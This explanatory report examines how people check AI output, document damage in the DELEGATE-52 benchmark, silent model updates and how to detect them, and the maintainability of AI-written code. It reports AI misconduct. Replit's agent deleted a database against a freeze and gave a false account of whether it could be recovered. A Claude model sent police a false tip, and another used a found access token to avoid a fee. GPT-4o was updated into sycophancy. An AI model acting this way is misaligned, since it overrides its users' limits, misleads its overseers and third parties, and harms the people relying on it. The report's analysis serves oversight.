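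Developers who review an AI agent's code carefully often pay less attention to the actions it asks to take. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behavior, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

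People can approve more of an AI's actions without supervising it less. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have learned that watching for signs of trouble is a better use of their attention than reading every command. This works only if they can notice problems in time and undo the damage.

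### Who checks better

Expertise helps most when it covers the thing that might be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that experts over-rely on AI especially when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. By contrast, Virk and Liu's marketers had the relevant knowledge, about holidays, but many did not apply it to an unfamiliar kind of analysis. The finance officer could make the same mistake, because she knows that staff use bank cards but might not think to ask which table the assistant added up.

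People's habits of thought also affect how readily they accept what an AI tells them. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were the best at resisting persuasion. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted false information. The people least misled by it tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the chatbot's response and then work more independently, while those most misled kept going back to the chatbot's text.

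People also check more when errors have consequences for them, though money alone has a modest effect. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that also measured confidence, these incentives reduced how often people with access to AI asked for its advice, from 5.4 to 4.9 of six questions, and raised their share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. People without AI got 33% right under the same incentives.

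Shaw and Nave got a larger effect in their third experiment by combining money with feedback. Participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group given neither. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. The design cannot separate the effects of money and feedback, but the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback caused much of the improvement.

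People who are accountable at work have more at stake than a few cents. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents gave the same reason for checking, and one wrote, "Always as I am responsible for the results." The finance officer's responsibility for the accounts should make her more careful, but it doesn't help her identify which of 500 plausible figures is wrong.

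### When people rely too little

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms human judgement (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, *Healthy skepticism in AI*, 2026). Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. A finance officer who catches the assistant making one bad mistake might go back to adding up the ledger by hand, and make more mistakes than the assistant would have.

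People in Shaw and Nave's study often under-used the chatbot in this way. When it was set to be correct, people with access to it still got 29% of the puzzles wrong, mainly because they had not asked it. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was wrong only 2% of the time, then in 100 puzzles they would get about 28 wrong when it had the right answer and one or two wrong when it did not. Too little reliance would then be by far the bigger source of error, although people might well consult a chatbot more often once they knew it was that good.

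People who cannot write a query may have to choose between an imperfect tool and no answer. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite an older study in which people with little knowledge of SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks with a plain-language database tool, compared with 56 with a search interface based on menus of filters.

Less checking is also worthwhile when models make fewer errors. If the charity's assistant were wrong only 0.2% of the time, its 500 answers would contain about one error. Checking them all would still cost £7,500 but save only £500 on average, because the officer would have a 50% chance of catching a £1,000 error. The officer would do better to spend a few hours checking only the figures that go into the annual accounts, where a mistake could cost far more.

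## Can an AI damage data or documents without anyone noticing?

When the charity's assistant misreads a question about travel costs, the ledger is unchanged, and a better query will give the right total. A mistake does more lasting harm if the assistant makes it while editing the ledger. Suppose the finance officer asks it to tidy the expense categories, and it also drops three payments and changes the date of a fourth. Later queries will run without an error message but give wrong totals, and she can no longer use the ledger to check them.

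In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research measured how much damage of this kind language models do. Their test, DELEGATE-52, simulates a person who hands a model one edit after another without reviewing the results.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

Damage from editing is hard to measure because there is usually no correct edited version to compare with. The researchers got around this by pairing every edit with a second one that reverses it. One of their test documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction asks the model to split the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense. The second, in a new session with no memory of the first, asks it to merge the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in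 content is damage. The reconstruction score is

score = sim(s, g(f(s)))

Here s is the original document, f(s) is the model's attempt at the edit, and g is its attempt to undo that edit. The function sim compares the result with the original and gives 100% if the content is the same.

Suppose the charity's ledger has 400 payments, and after the split and merge 8 are missing and 12 have the wrong amount. Counting only the intact payments would give a score of 95%. The researchers wrote a more careful comparison program for each field. The one for recipes weights the ingredients at 40%, the steps at 40% and the tips at 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

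The model then gets another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back, and starts from its last output. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits, and the researchers always compare the result with the first version.

The study uses 310 such work environments in 52 fields, from accounting and computer code to crystallography and music notation. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and five to ten pairs of edits. It also has related files the model doesn't need, such as Hack Club's expense policy, because an assistant at work would come across those too.

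A model could get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To test for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It classified 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts at the edit. About one step in six was only a partial attempt. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### How much of the documents survived

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 19 models, with 80.9% after 20 edits. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%. These three lost an average of 25%, compared with 50% across all 19. The 50% average includes small and old models that few people would now choose for this work, such as GPT-4o, which scored 14.7%.

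The models did far better with Python code, which 17 of the 19 edited with practically no loss. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Models did best with repetitive, structured text and worst with ordinary prose. This fits earlier findings that models are strongest where a program can check their answers during training, as it can with code. So a programmer who has seen an agent handle Python well has little reason to expect it to handle an earnings statement equally well.

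Stronger models also do a different sort of damage. Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for the two Claude models, where the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Someone may notice if a ledger loses 30 lines, because it gets shorter, but a ledger with 30 wrong amounts stays the same length and looks fine.

The researchers also used the method to test nine image-editing models on six photographs. None scored much above 30% after 20 edits, though damage to a picture is often easier to see than a wrong date in a ledger.

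### Small losses and sudden ones

Errors build up because each session starts from the last one's output. If a payment has vanished by the third edit, the model has nothing to restore it from at the fourth. Suppose a model loses 1% of the remaining content at every step. After 20 steps the share left is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so a ledger of 1,000 payments would have about 818 intact. To keep 98% after 20 steps, a model could lose only about 0.1% per step, or one payment in a thousand.

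| | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady loss of 1% per edit | 98.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

Gemini finishes close to the 1% line, but it loses 3.2 points in the first two edits and nothing in the last two. GPT-5.4 also loses content more slowly in later edits. At its initial rate, it would have finished at about 56%.

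Part of this slowing comes from the design of the test. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the researchers had to repeat some, and models handle repeats better. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% when it did one pair of edits ten times and 66.9% when it did a variety of pairs. Using ten different pairs for every document would probably have caused more damage. The losses also continue after the twentieth edit, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7% in runs of 100 edits.

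Individual documents also degrade much less smoothly than the averages suggest. A typical document comes through several round trips almost intact and then loses a lot at once. Laban and colleagues call a drop of ten points or more in a single round trip a critical failure, and such failures caused 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. With Gemini, 38% of the runs had at least one. Their figures imply that these runs lost about 50 points each to critical failures, while smaller errors took away an average of about 3 points per run. The 1% model therefore gives roughly the right total for Gemini but not how the loss was distributed. Most of its documents were nearly fine, and a large minority were badly damaged.

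This makes an early check less reassuring than it seems. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip. Suppose the finance officer compares her ledger with the original at that point, finds no serious damage and stops checking. If her work resembled the test, the chance of a critical failure by the twentieth edit would be about one in three. Such a large loss should be easier to find than scattered small errors, but only if she looks again and still has the original.

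Early scores are also a poor basis for choosing a model. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, were almost level after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%. After 20 edits, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi to 64.1%.

### Tools, longer documents and AI judges

In the main test, the models had to write out the edited files in full, which gave them many chances to make mistakes. An agent with tools could change only the necessary lines or write a short program to make the edits. The researchers therefore gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and for running Python. All four did worse, by about 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models read far more text when they used tools, and they often rewrote whole files anyway. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits, and GPT-4.1 for only 10%.

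This is weak evidence against well-designed agents because the setup was basic, as the researchers acknowledge. They also left out jobs that a short program could do by itself, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they did not think such jobs represented what users delegate. That is doubtful, since a finance officer who cannot program has good reason to ask an AI to sort a spreadsheet. A program can sort the rows without retyping the amounts in them, so tools may well help more in an ordinary office than they did in this test.

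Damage was worse in longer documents. The researchers took a long document from each of five fields, including accounting and spreadsheets, and cut it down to several lengths. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. In the main test, GPT-5.4 scored 71.5% with irrelevant files present and 77.8% without them.

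When AI judges were used to check for damage, they tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked like the originals. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate, from 0 to 100, how closely the meaning of a model's final document matched the original. Some pairs are easy to judge because half of the text is missing, so the researchers looked separately at pairs of similar length. On those, GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the scores from the comparison programs, so they explained about 22% of the variation in those scores.

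GPT-5.4 could compare both versions, which the finance officer can't do if she keeps only the current ledger. But it was given a general instruction to judge similarity, and an AI told to count the payments and add up the amounts might do much better. The comparison programs can also make mistakes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### How closely the test resembles office work

The test has a model split a ledger and merge it again, convert it to euros and back, and so on for ten rounds, which users don't ask an assistant to do. A finance officer might need only the first half of a round trip. Because the score covers the whole trip, it can't show whether the model made its mistake in the edit or in undoing it. Some edits are reversible only because the instructions tell the model to keep a separate record of information such as the original order of the sections. A model that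 loses this record gets a lower score, though a real user may not care about the old order.

Other features of the test probably make it too easy. The documents are short, and the instructions are complete and precise. Real users often begin with a vague request and correct it over several messages, and Laban and others found earlier that models perform considerably worse in such conversations. The test also leaves out irreversible edits, such as condensing a report, where lost content would be harder to prove.

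The test differs from careful office work mainly in that no person looks at the document between edits. After the paper attracted attention, the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking that does not measure whether models complete their tasks or satisfy users. It also says production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and tools made for a particular field.

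That is plausible for a ledger, because accounting software can refuse to save a merged file if its total differs from the total before the split. But the clarification gives no figures for how much such checks help, and it reaffirms the main result that strong models had a loss of 19–34% over 20 edits, but less than 1% for Python.

The test shows that models can damage documents without producing an error message. It had no human participants either, so it does not show how often people would overlook the damage. The experiments on checking suggest they would overlook some of it, especially wrong amounts that look plausible.

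The scores are also getting old, since the newest OpenAI model in the test dates from March 2026. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the previous 16 months, and stronger models have come out since. The best models of December 2026 probably do less damage than these figures suggest, at least on similar documents.

### A deleted database and a false report

An agent can also give a false account of what it has done. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database despite his freeze on all changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin questioned the agent, it acknowledged running commands without permission. SFist (2025) reported that he also accused it of covering up the deletion with made-up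 reports and user data.

The agent told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, and he seemed to believe it. But the news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that returns a project, including its database, to an earlier state. Lemkin eventually tried the rollback despite the agent's advice and got his data back, according to the technology blogger Vanlightly. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and said that the company had backups, in a reply quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

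The agent made its admission when Lemkin questioned it, but only the rollback showed that its claim about recovery was false. An empty database is easy to notice if someone opens it. The danger is greater when the user relies on the agent both to change the data and to describe its condition, because the same faulty model then causes the damage and reports on it. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is also poor evidence of what went wrong, since it came from the model that had been wrong about the rollback. The claim about made-up data rests on Lemkin's own account, but the evidence for the deletion does not.

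### A false tip in police records

People who keep records may not know that an AI has added to their records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing.

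Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident. The model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. On 18 July it reached a police page with a tip form. It left the name and contact fields empty and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time, although the site gave no description of the killer.

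The police system marked the tip as spam and never passed it on to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic only discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company did not notify the police until 7 or 8 October (accounts differ), a delay the police called "unacceptable".

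The spam filter kept the harm small, but all the police had was an anonymous tip that read as if a witness had written it. Only Anthropic's logs connected the tip to an AI, so the police depended on the company to check those logs and report what it found.

Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. It explains most of the other cases as "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it should stop. For instance, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". They come from tests and internal use, and the company published them as examples, so they don't show how often an office assistant would do something similar. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During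 Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Logs help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, from January 2026.

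Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other incident as serious. The record of the January incident had existed for about seven months before anyone at the company realised what it contained.

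## Can users tell when the model or the data behind it has changed?

An AI interface can start giving wrong answers even when it hasn't damaged anything. Someone may have changed the model service, which includes the model's weights and everything the provider runs around them, such as hidden instructions, safety filters and the routing of requests to servers. Or someone may have changed what the model reads, by renaming a column, giving a category a new code or altering a tool that an agent uses. The user sees only an answer in either case, but the remedies differ. For example, the charity's accounting supplier can explain a new category code but not a change to the model.

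### A category split in two

Suppose the charity spends £4,000 a month on staff travel, including £1,200 on hotels. The assistant runs a saved query that adds up every payment with the code `travel`. On 1 June the supplier moves hotels to a new code, `accommodation`. The query still runs, because the other travel payments still have the old code. From June it returns £2,800 a month, so the total for the financial year is £36,000 instead of £48,000.

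The officer might notice the 30% drop in June. She would be less likely to notice a problem if the supplier also recoded the old payments, because the query would then return £33,600 for both this year and last year. Only a figure from before the change, such as the one in last year's published accounts, would reveal it.

A saved query doesn't help here, because it applies an old rule to data whose meaning has changed. An assistant that writes a new query each time might look through the codes first and ask about `accommodation`, but it might also do worse. If the supplier renames the column `paid_on`, a saved query stops with an error message, whereas the assistant may respond to the error by trying `trip_date` and report a plausible total.

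The officer can catch the split without understanding the model. She can compare the list of codes with last month's, or check whether the categories in her report still add up to the charity's total spending. They would now be £1,200 a month short. The ledger is invented, but OpenAI's logging fault of November 2025 caused a similar apparent drop in the use of a ChatGPT feature.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified AI failures by cause, separating answers based on out-of-date documents from answers that changed because the provider had updated the model. Of 36 incidents in public sources, 53% were silent, meaning they were found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This percentage is a poor guide to how common silent failures are, because a failure that nobody found can't appear in court papers or company reports. Silent faults are also older than AI interfaces.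 One of Bajaj's examples is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran branches.

### Aliases and fixed versions

Software usually reaches a hosted model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. Each request names a model, and some names are aliases that the provider can redirect to a newer model at any time. Others, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, are fixed versions, which should always lead to the same model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the alias `deepseek-chat` had pointed to ten successive releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed them in its public release notes, but a program using the alias would have kept running with no warning that the model had changed.

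A fixed version keeps the model the same, but the service around it can still change. OpenAI's API has returned a "system fingerprint" with its answers, a code for the set-up that handled the request. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of change. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by repeatedly sending the same prompt with the same settings. Each of the four fixed versions they tested returned between 37 and 163 different codes.

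With so many fingerprint codes in use, a developer can learn very little from seeing a new one. The request may only have gone to different hardware, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not test whether the answers changed when the code did. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint as outdated and left it out of its newer interface.

A customer who stays on a fixed version only postpones a change, because providers eventually withdraw old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, although Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. The finance officer may not even be able to postpone a change, because the company that makes her assistant chooses the model.

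### What providers disclose

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how well companies document changes to their models. It covers nine model providers and seven hosts, which are companies that run other firms' models. The providers could earn up to 37 points for things like stable version names, change logs and safety reports that identify the version tested. They averaged 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8).

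All nine providers offered dated or numbered versions, and eight published change logs, but the logs covered launches and prices better than changes in how existing models behaved. Only two publicly listed the fixed version each alias currently pointed to. None of the seven that ran both an API and a chatbot disclosed which fixed version the chatbot used.

No provider let outsiders confirm that the model it served was the one in its published evaluation. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but does not link them to dated versions in the API. Anthropic came closest by stating that it had tested the final release of Claude Opus 4.7, which has a fixed name. Customers still have to trust that the API serves that release with the same instructions and filters. Outsiders could run their own tests, but six of the nine providers have terms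 that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover such tests.

The score measures how much a provider discloses, not how often its models change, so Meta's models may change less often than OpenAI's. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence. On a separate four-point scale for hosts, six scored three and one scored two. Two of these hosts show that providers could disclose more. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it stores each model's weights, which can affect the output. Replicate labels every deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so users can later check whether it has changed.

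### Detecting a change from outside

Researchers first looked for changes by giving models the same test at different times. The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts that study's finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June, and describes this as a change without a new version. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that Chen and colleagues compared openly different versions. The measure is also ambiguous, because good code can fail to run directly if the model adds text around it.

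Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper and more sensitive method. Some APIs return not only the chosen token but also the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest candidates. A monitoring program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records these log probabilities. They vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding, so the program compares the averages from two batches of requests:

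S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens, aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first batch, and bᵢ is its average in the second. Suppose there are two tokens, and the first's average moves from −0.5 to −0.9 while the second's moves from −1.2 to −1.0. The differences are 0.4 and 0.2, so S is 0.3. To check whether rounding alone could explain this, the program repeatedly shuffles all the requests into two random batches and recalculates S. If random batches rarely differ by as much as 0.3, something has probably changed.

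In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeating a set of 100 algebra questions.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. They made the alarm stricter, requiring S to be above 1 and far outside the endpoint's normal range. An S of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

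Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so most of the changes would have been in those models anyway. But OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no detected changes. One of them was `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints. They collected the fingerprints in a different period, but the contrast suggests that many changes to the set-up barely affect the output.

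An alarm doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse, or whether the provider changed the model or only its hardware. The researchers also don't know how many of the 37 alarms were false. They asked four providers about some of the earlier alarms. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a limit on the length of answers. It works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, did so.

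Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make it give the same one every time. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected changes at eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many weights. A customer who did not read the log would have gone on using the old name for a different model.

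### How many answers a user would have to check

The finance officer wants to know whether her assistant makes more mistakes than it used to. Suppose an update lowers its accuracy from 95% to 90%, which doubles the number of errors. If she checks a random sample of answers from before the update and another from after it, the number she needs in each sample is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

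The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The products in the second bracket measure how much right-or-wrong results vary by chance at each level of accuracy, and the 0.05 at the end is the size of the fall.

She would need about 860 checks in all, which would cost £12,900 at £15 each. By the time she had enough answers from after the update, about 43 of them would be wrong. Detecting a drop to 70% would take only about 32 checks in each period.

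She can save a lot of work by asking the same questions before and after. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that only the questions on which the result switches between right and wrong are evidence of a change in accuracy. Suppose 6% of the answers go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, which is again a fall of five points. The number of questions she needs is now

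n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 210

She also has to work out the correct answers only once. With 210 questions, she would expect about 13 answers to get worse and 2 to improve. If accuracy had not changed, a switch would be equally likely in either direction, and the chance that at least 13 of the 15 switches were for the worse would be 0.4%. Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to switch, such as very easy ones, because they add work without helping to detect a decline. With large sets of questions, their method detected falls in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

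The charity should run its test questions on a frozen copy of the ledger, so that any fall in accuracy must come from the model service or from chance. Separately, the officer can run a saved query on the live ledger for the travel total of a year whose accounts are closed. The query does not use a language model and the total should never change, so if it does, someone has changed the data. This check takes seconds and would catch a supplier who recoded old payments. It would miss a change that affects only new payments, so she still needs to look at the list of codes.

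### How providers found their own faults

Providers can test their models far more than a finance officer can, but they too have been slow to find faults. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI later rolled the update back (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). It admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was "slightly off", and that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

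Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of its own faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026.

| Fault | What had changed | Began | Main fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | Training | 25 April 2025 | From 28 April |
| Some Claude requests go to the wrong servers | Routing | 5 August 2025 | 4 September |
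| Claude inserts stray characters and coding errors | Server settings | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| Claude sometimes loses the likeliest next token | Token selection, exposing a compiler bug | 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September |
| Claude Code reasons less | Default setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Claude Code forgets its earlier reasoning | Product code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| Claude Code writes worse code | Hidden instructions | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

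Only the first of these faults came from retraining the model. A fixed model version would not have protected customers from the wrong routing or the compiler bug. It also would not have helped Claude Code users with the three faults of 2026, which were in the product built around the model. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API avoided those three faults.

In 2025, a routing fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users whose requests went to the wrong server were likely to be sent there again, so some people were affected much more than others. Anthropic's tests missed this and other faults that year, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations with errors. The faults overlapped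 and affected different users, so the complaints looked like random variation.

Something similar happened in 2026, when an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions made Claude Code worse. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in one evaluation.

Anthropic says users' reports enabled it to find and fix the problems of 2026. Many of those users were programmers, who could see when the tool repeated itself or their code got worse. But a finance officer whose travel total is £12,000 too low sees a normal-looking number and has no reason to report it.

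Telling users about a change doesn't solve the problem on its own either. Anthropic announced the March change to the default setting in a message in Claude Code. Users still reported that the tool seemed less intelligent, and most kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to see. A provider may also be unable to give advance notice because it did not intend the change. Chauvin and colleagues describe three occasions in 2025 when X users received a version of xAI's Grok with altered hidden instructions. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees.

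Providers can report a suspected fault before they have confirmed it. OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on its status page on 27 October while it was still investigating whether there was a problem and whom it affected.

### Testing an update before using it

Companies that build on ordinary software libraries usually choose when to install a new version, and they test it first. Chishti and colleagues propose doing the same with models. A company would write down what it requires of the model, group its tests by the harm a failure could do, and adopt an update only if every group passes. For an assistant that writes code, it might require 95% of database functions to pass their tests, all structured data to have the right format and no security violations. The company would check each group separately because an update can improve the average score while breaking something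 one customer needs.

Chishti and colleagues tested 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable between models, but structured data did not. Some models returned empty results, and one wrapped its output in extra information, which could break a program that expects a particular format. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one the next. They suggest that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure, but the model's ordinary randomness could explain a single failure just as well.

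The charity could start with 20 questions that matter to its accounts and that the assistant currently answers correctly every time. If an update made the assistant get 10% of such questions wrong, there would be about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that it still answered all 20 correctly. So the charity would usually notice the problem, but it couldn't measure from so few questions how much accuracy had fallen.

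A customer can test an update before adopting it only if the old version remains available during the test. With an alias or a finished product, the update may already be in use when the test runs. Testing can then limit how long the customer relies on a worse model, provided the customer has an alternative to switch to.

### Why providers update without notice

Providers make most unannounced updates for practical reasons, not to deceive anyone. Ristea and Mavroudis note that providers change their systems for maintenance, safety and capacity, and may release a change to a few users at a time. If a provider finds a way past its safety filters, announcing the fix in advance could help people exploit the weakness first. Running many old versions also ties up hardware, and most users would probably prefer the improved model to a choice of ten versions.

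Providers may not know what to announce, either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI has explained its thin release notes by saying that researchers lack good methods for tracking and communicating subtle improvements at scale. Anthropic's faults make this more believable, because the company's own tests at first failed to find what users were complaining about. Notices of every change to every server would also be useless to the finance officer, who would soon stop reading them.

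These are good reasons not to announce every change in advance, but much weaker ones for not recording which version produced an answer, or for not publishing the details of a security fix once it is in place. Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring new safety tests for a large shift in a model's abilities, updated documentation for a measurable drift in its behaviour, and a log entry for a change to hidden instructions, filters or routing. With such a log, a finance officer whose July total had fallen could see whether the model service had changed since June. If it hadn't, she could ask the accounting supplier instead.

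## Is software built with AI harder to maintain?

Suppose the finance officer has traced a wrong total to the forty rules the assistant wrote for the ledger. Someone now has to change those rules, perhaps a contractor who has never seen them. Researchers can test directly whether AI makes this harder by asking one developer to change another's code. These tests are expensive, so most studies use substitutes, such as the number of warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems.

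### When a person takes over

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether software built with AI is harder to maintain. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

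The developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. Times varied so much that this gap could easily be due to chance (p-value 0.56). The data are consistent with AI-assisted code making the next developer anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The finished programs scored about the same, 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10, on CodeHealth, a rating from the company where Borg works that goes down when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow. An earlier abstract described "a modest speedup", but the journal version describes any gains as "at most small and highly uncertain".

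The second phase had only 75 people, not the 128 or more the researchers had wanted, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Borg and colleagues calculate that they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are people's own estimates.

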